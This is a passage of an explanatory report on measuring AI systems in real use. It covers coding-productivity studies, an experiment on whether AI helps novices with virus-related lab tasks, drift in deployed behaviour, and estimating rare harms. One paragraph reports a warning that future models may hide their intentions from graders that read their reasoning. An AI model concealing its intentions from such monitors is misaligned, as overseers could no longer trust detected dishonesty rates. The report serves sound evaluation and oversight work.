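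Records of ordinary work cover far more people, but the result depends heavily on what researchers count. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes an MIT and Wharton School study of over 100,000 developers. When developers used agents that edit code alongside them, lines of code rose by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and software releases by only 20%. The researchers attribute the difference to later stages that still depend on people. METR's first experiment shows why lines of code are a poor measure. Developers using AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work but took longer to finish.

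### Novices in a laboratory

By 2025, leading models were outscoring experts on tests of virology and laboratory troubleshooting, so researchers worried that the models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helps people do laboratory work.

In one study, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The core sequence of tasks consisted of growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

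Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain the difference. They also generally got further through the steps.

With only nine completions, the experiment can't show that AI makes no difference. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, an experiment of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

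The gap between the benchmark and laboratory results has several possible explanations. Experts write benchmark questions in technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues can't say how much each explanation contributes.

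The participants used models from mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in the last weeks. They had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, specialised tools or more skilled users could do better. A safety rule may depend on what a determined group could achieve, which this experiment on typical novices did not measure.

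### Why a field result expires

When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models in the experiment were at least six months old. METR's first experiment became outdated because the developers changed as well as the models. Within a year, many developers had organised their work around agents and disliked working without them, so the same experiment no longer measured what it had before.

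A product's behaviour can drift even while its model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, rates changed more from week to week than from one model to the next. Changes in what people asked may explain some of this, but OpenAI also updated the hidden instructions during that time, so the researchers can't separate the causes. They now think a forecast should probably use only the most recent conversations, because the mix of requests may have changed since the older ones.

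Engineers correct for drift by recalibrating their instruments at regular intervals, and more often for instruments that drift quickly. Between calibrations, they may measure a check standard, an object whose value stays the same, to catch a sudden fault. Similarly, the company can rerun a fixed set of old tickets through its coding agent every month and also have engineers grade a random sample of current work.

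Comparing an agent's success on the old tickets with its success on current work helps to find the cause of a change. If success falls on both, the model, its hidden instructions or the harness has probably changed. If it falls only on current work, the requests have become harder or people have begun to use the agent differently. An agent can also improve on the old tickets while its success on current work stays level, because engineers have started to give it harder jobs.

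Such changes take a long time to detect when few results are graded each week. Suppose the success rate falls from 50% to 40%. With 100 graded results before the change and 100 after it, the difference has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a 10-point fall could easily be chance. With 400 in each group, the standard error is 3.5 points, and a 10-point fall is unlikely to be chance. An engineer who grades 50 results a week would need eight weeks to collect the second group.

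Since providers don't change their models on a fixed schedule, the company should also repeat the check whenever it learns of a new model version, new instructions or a new harness. The regular checks can catch unannounced changes.

Monitoring also needs a reliable measure. Developers in METR's first experiment thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so their own reports would have been misleading. OpenAI's graders for dishonesty read the model's private reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions. The rate of detected dishonesty could then fall just because the graders were missing more of it.

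Some effects take longer to appear than any single experiment lasts. Schwartz and Waters compare benchmarks to clinical trials and argue that AI also needs something like the monitoring that follows a drug's approval, which can detect side effects in ordinary patients. Their examples include staff losing important skills because they rely on a tool, and tools creating extra checking and rework, neither of which a test of the agent's patches would reveal.

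### Rare harms and harms that must not happen once

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, replaying a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of producing even one example. A released model that handled 100 million conversations a day would fail this way about ten times a day. Even if a failure never appeared in the 1.3 million conversations in OpenAI's study, the 3/n bound would rule out only failure rates above about one in 430,000.

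Developers can improve on this by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns a dangerous subject, and the model fails in one of every 10,000 of those and nowhere else. The overall failure rate is one in 10 million. Replaying 100,000 of the dangerous conversations would produce about ten failures, while replaying 100,000 conversations chosen at random would almost certainly produce none. But the developer has to know which subjects are dangerous, and needs a pool of 100 million conversations to find 100,000 dangerous ones. If the failure depends on a tool that the old model didn't have, replaying the old conversations may never trigger it.

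Learning about a harm from real use also requires the harm to happen. That is tolerable when a system writes a bad patch, which an engineer can reverse, but not when it helps someone start an epidemic.

Researchers can study harmful uses only through safer substitutes. Hong and colleagues used a laboratory virus in place of a dangerous one, split the work into separate tasks and provided the equipment and materials. Someone with bad intentions would have to obtain the equipment and materials and combine the steps, which could make the real task harder. But that person might have more time, more skill or a better model than the participants. The results could therefore overestimate or underestimate what that person could do.
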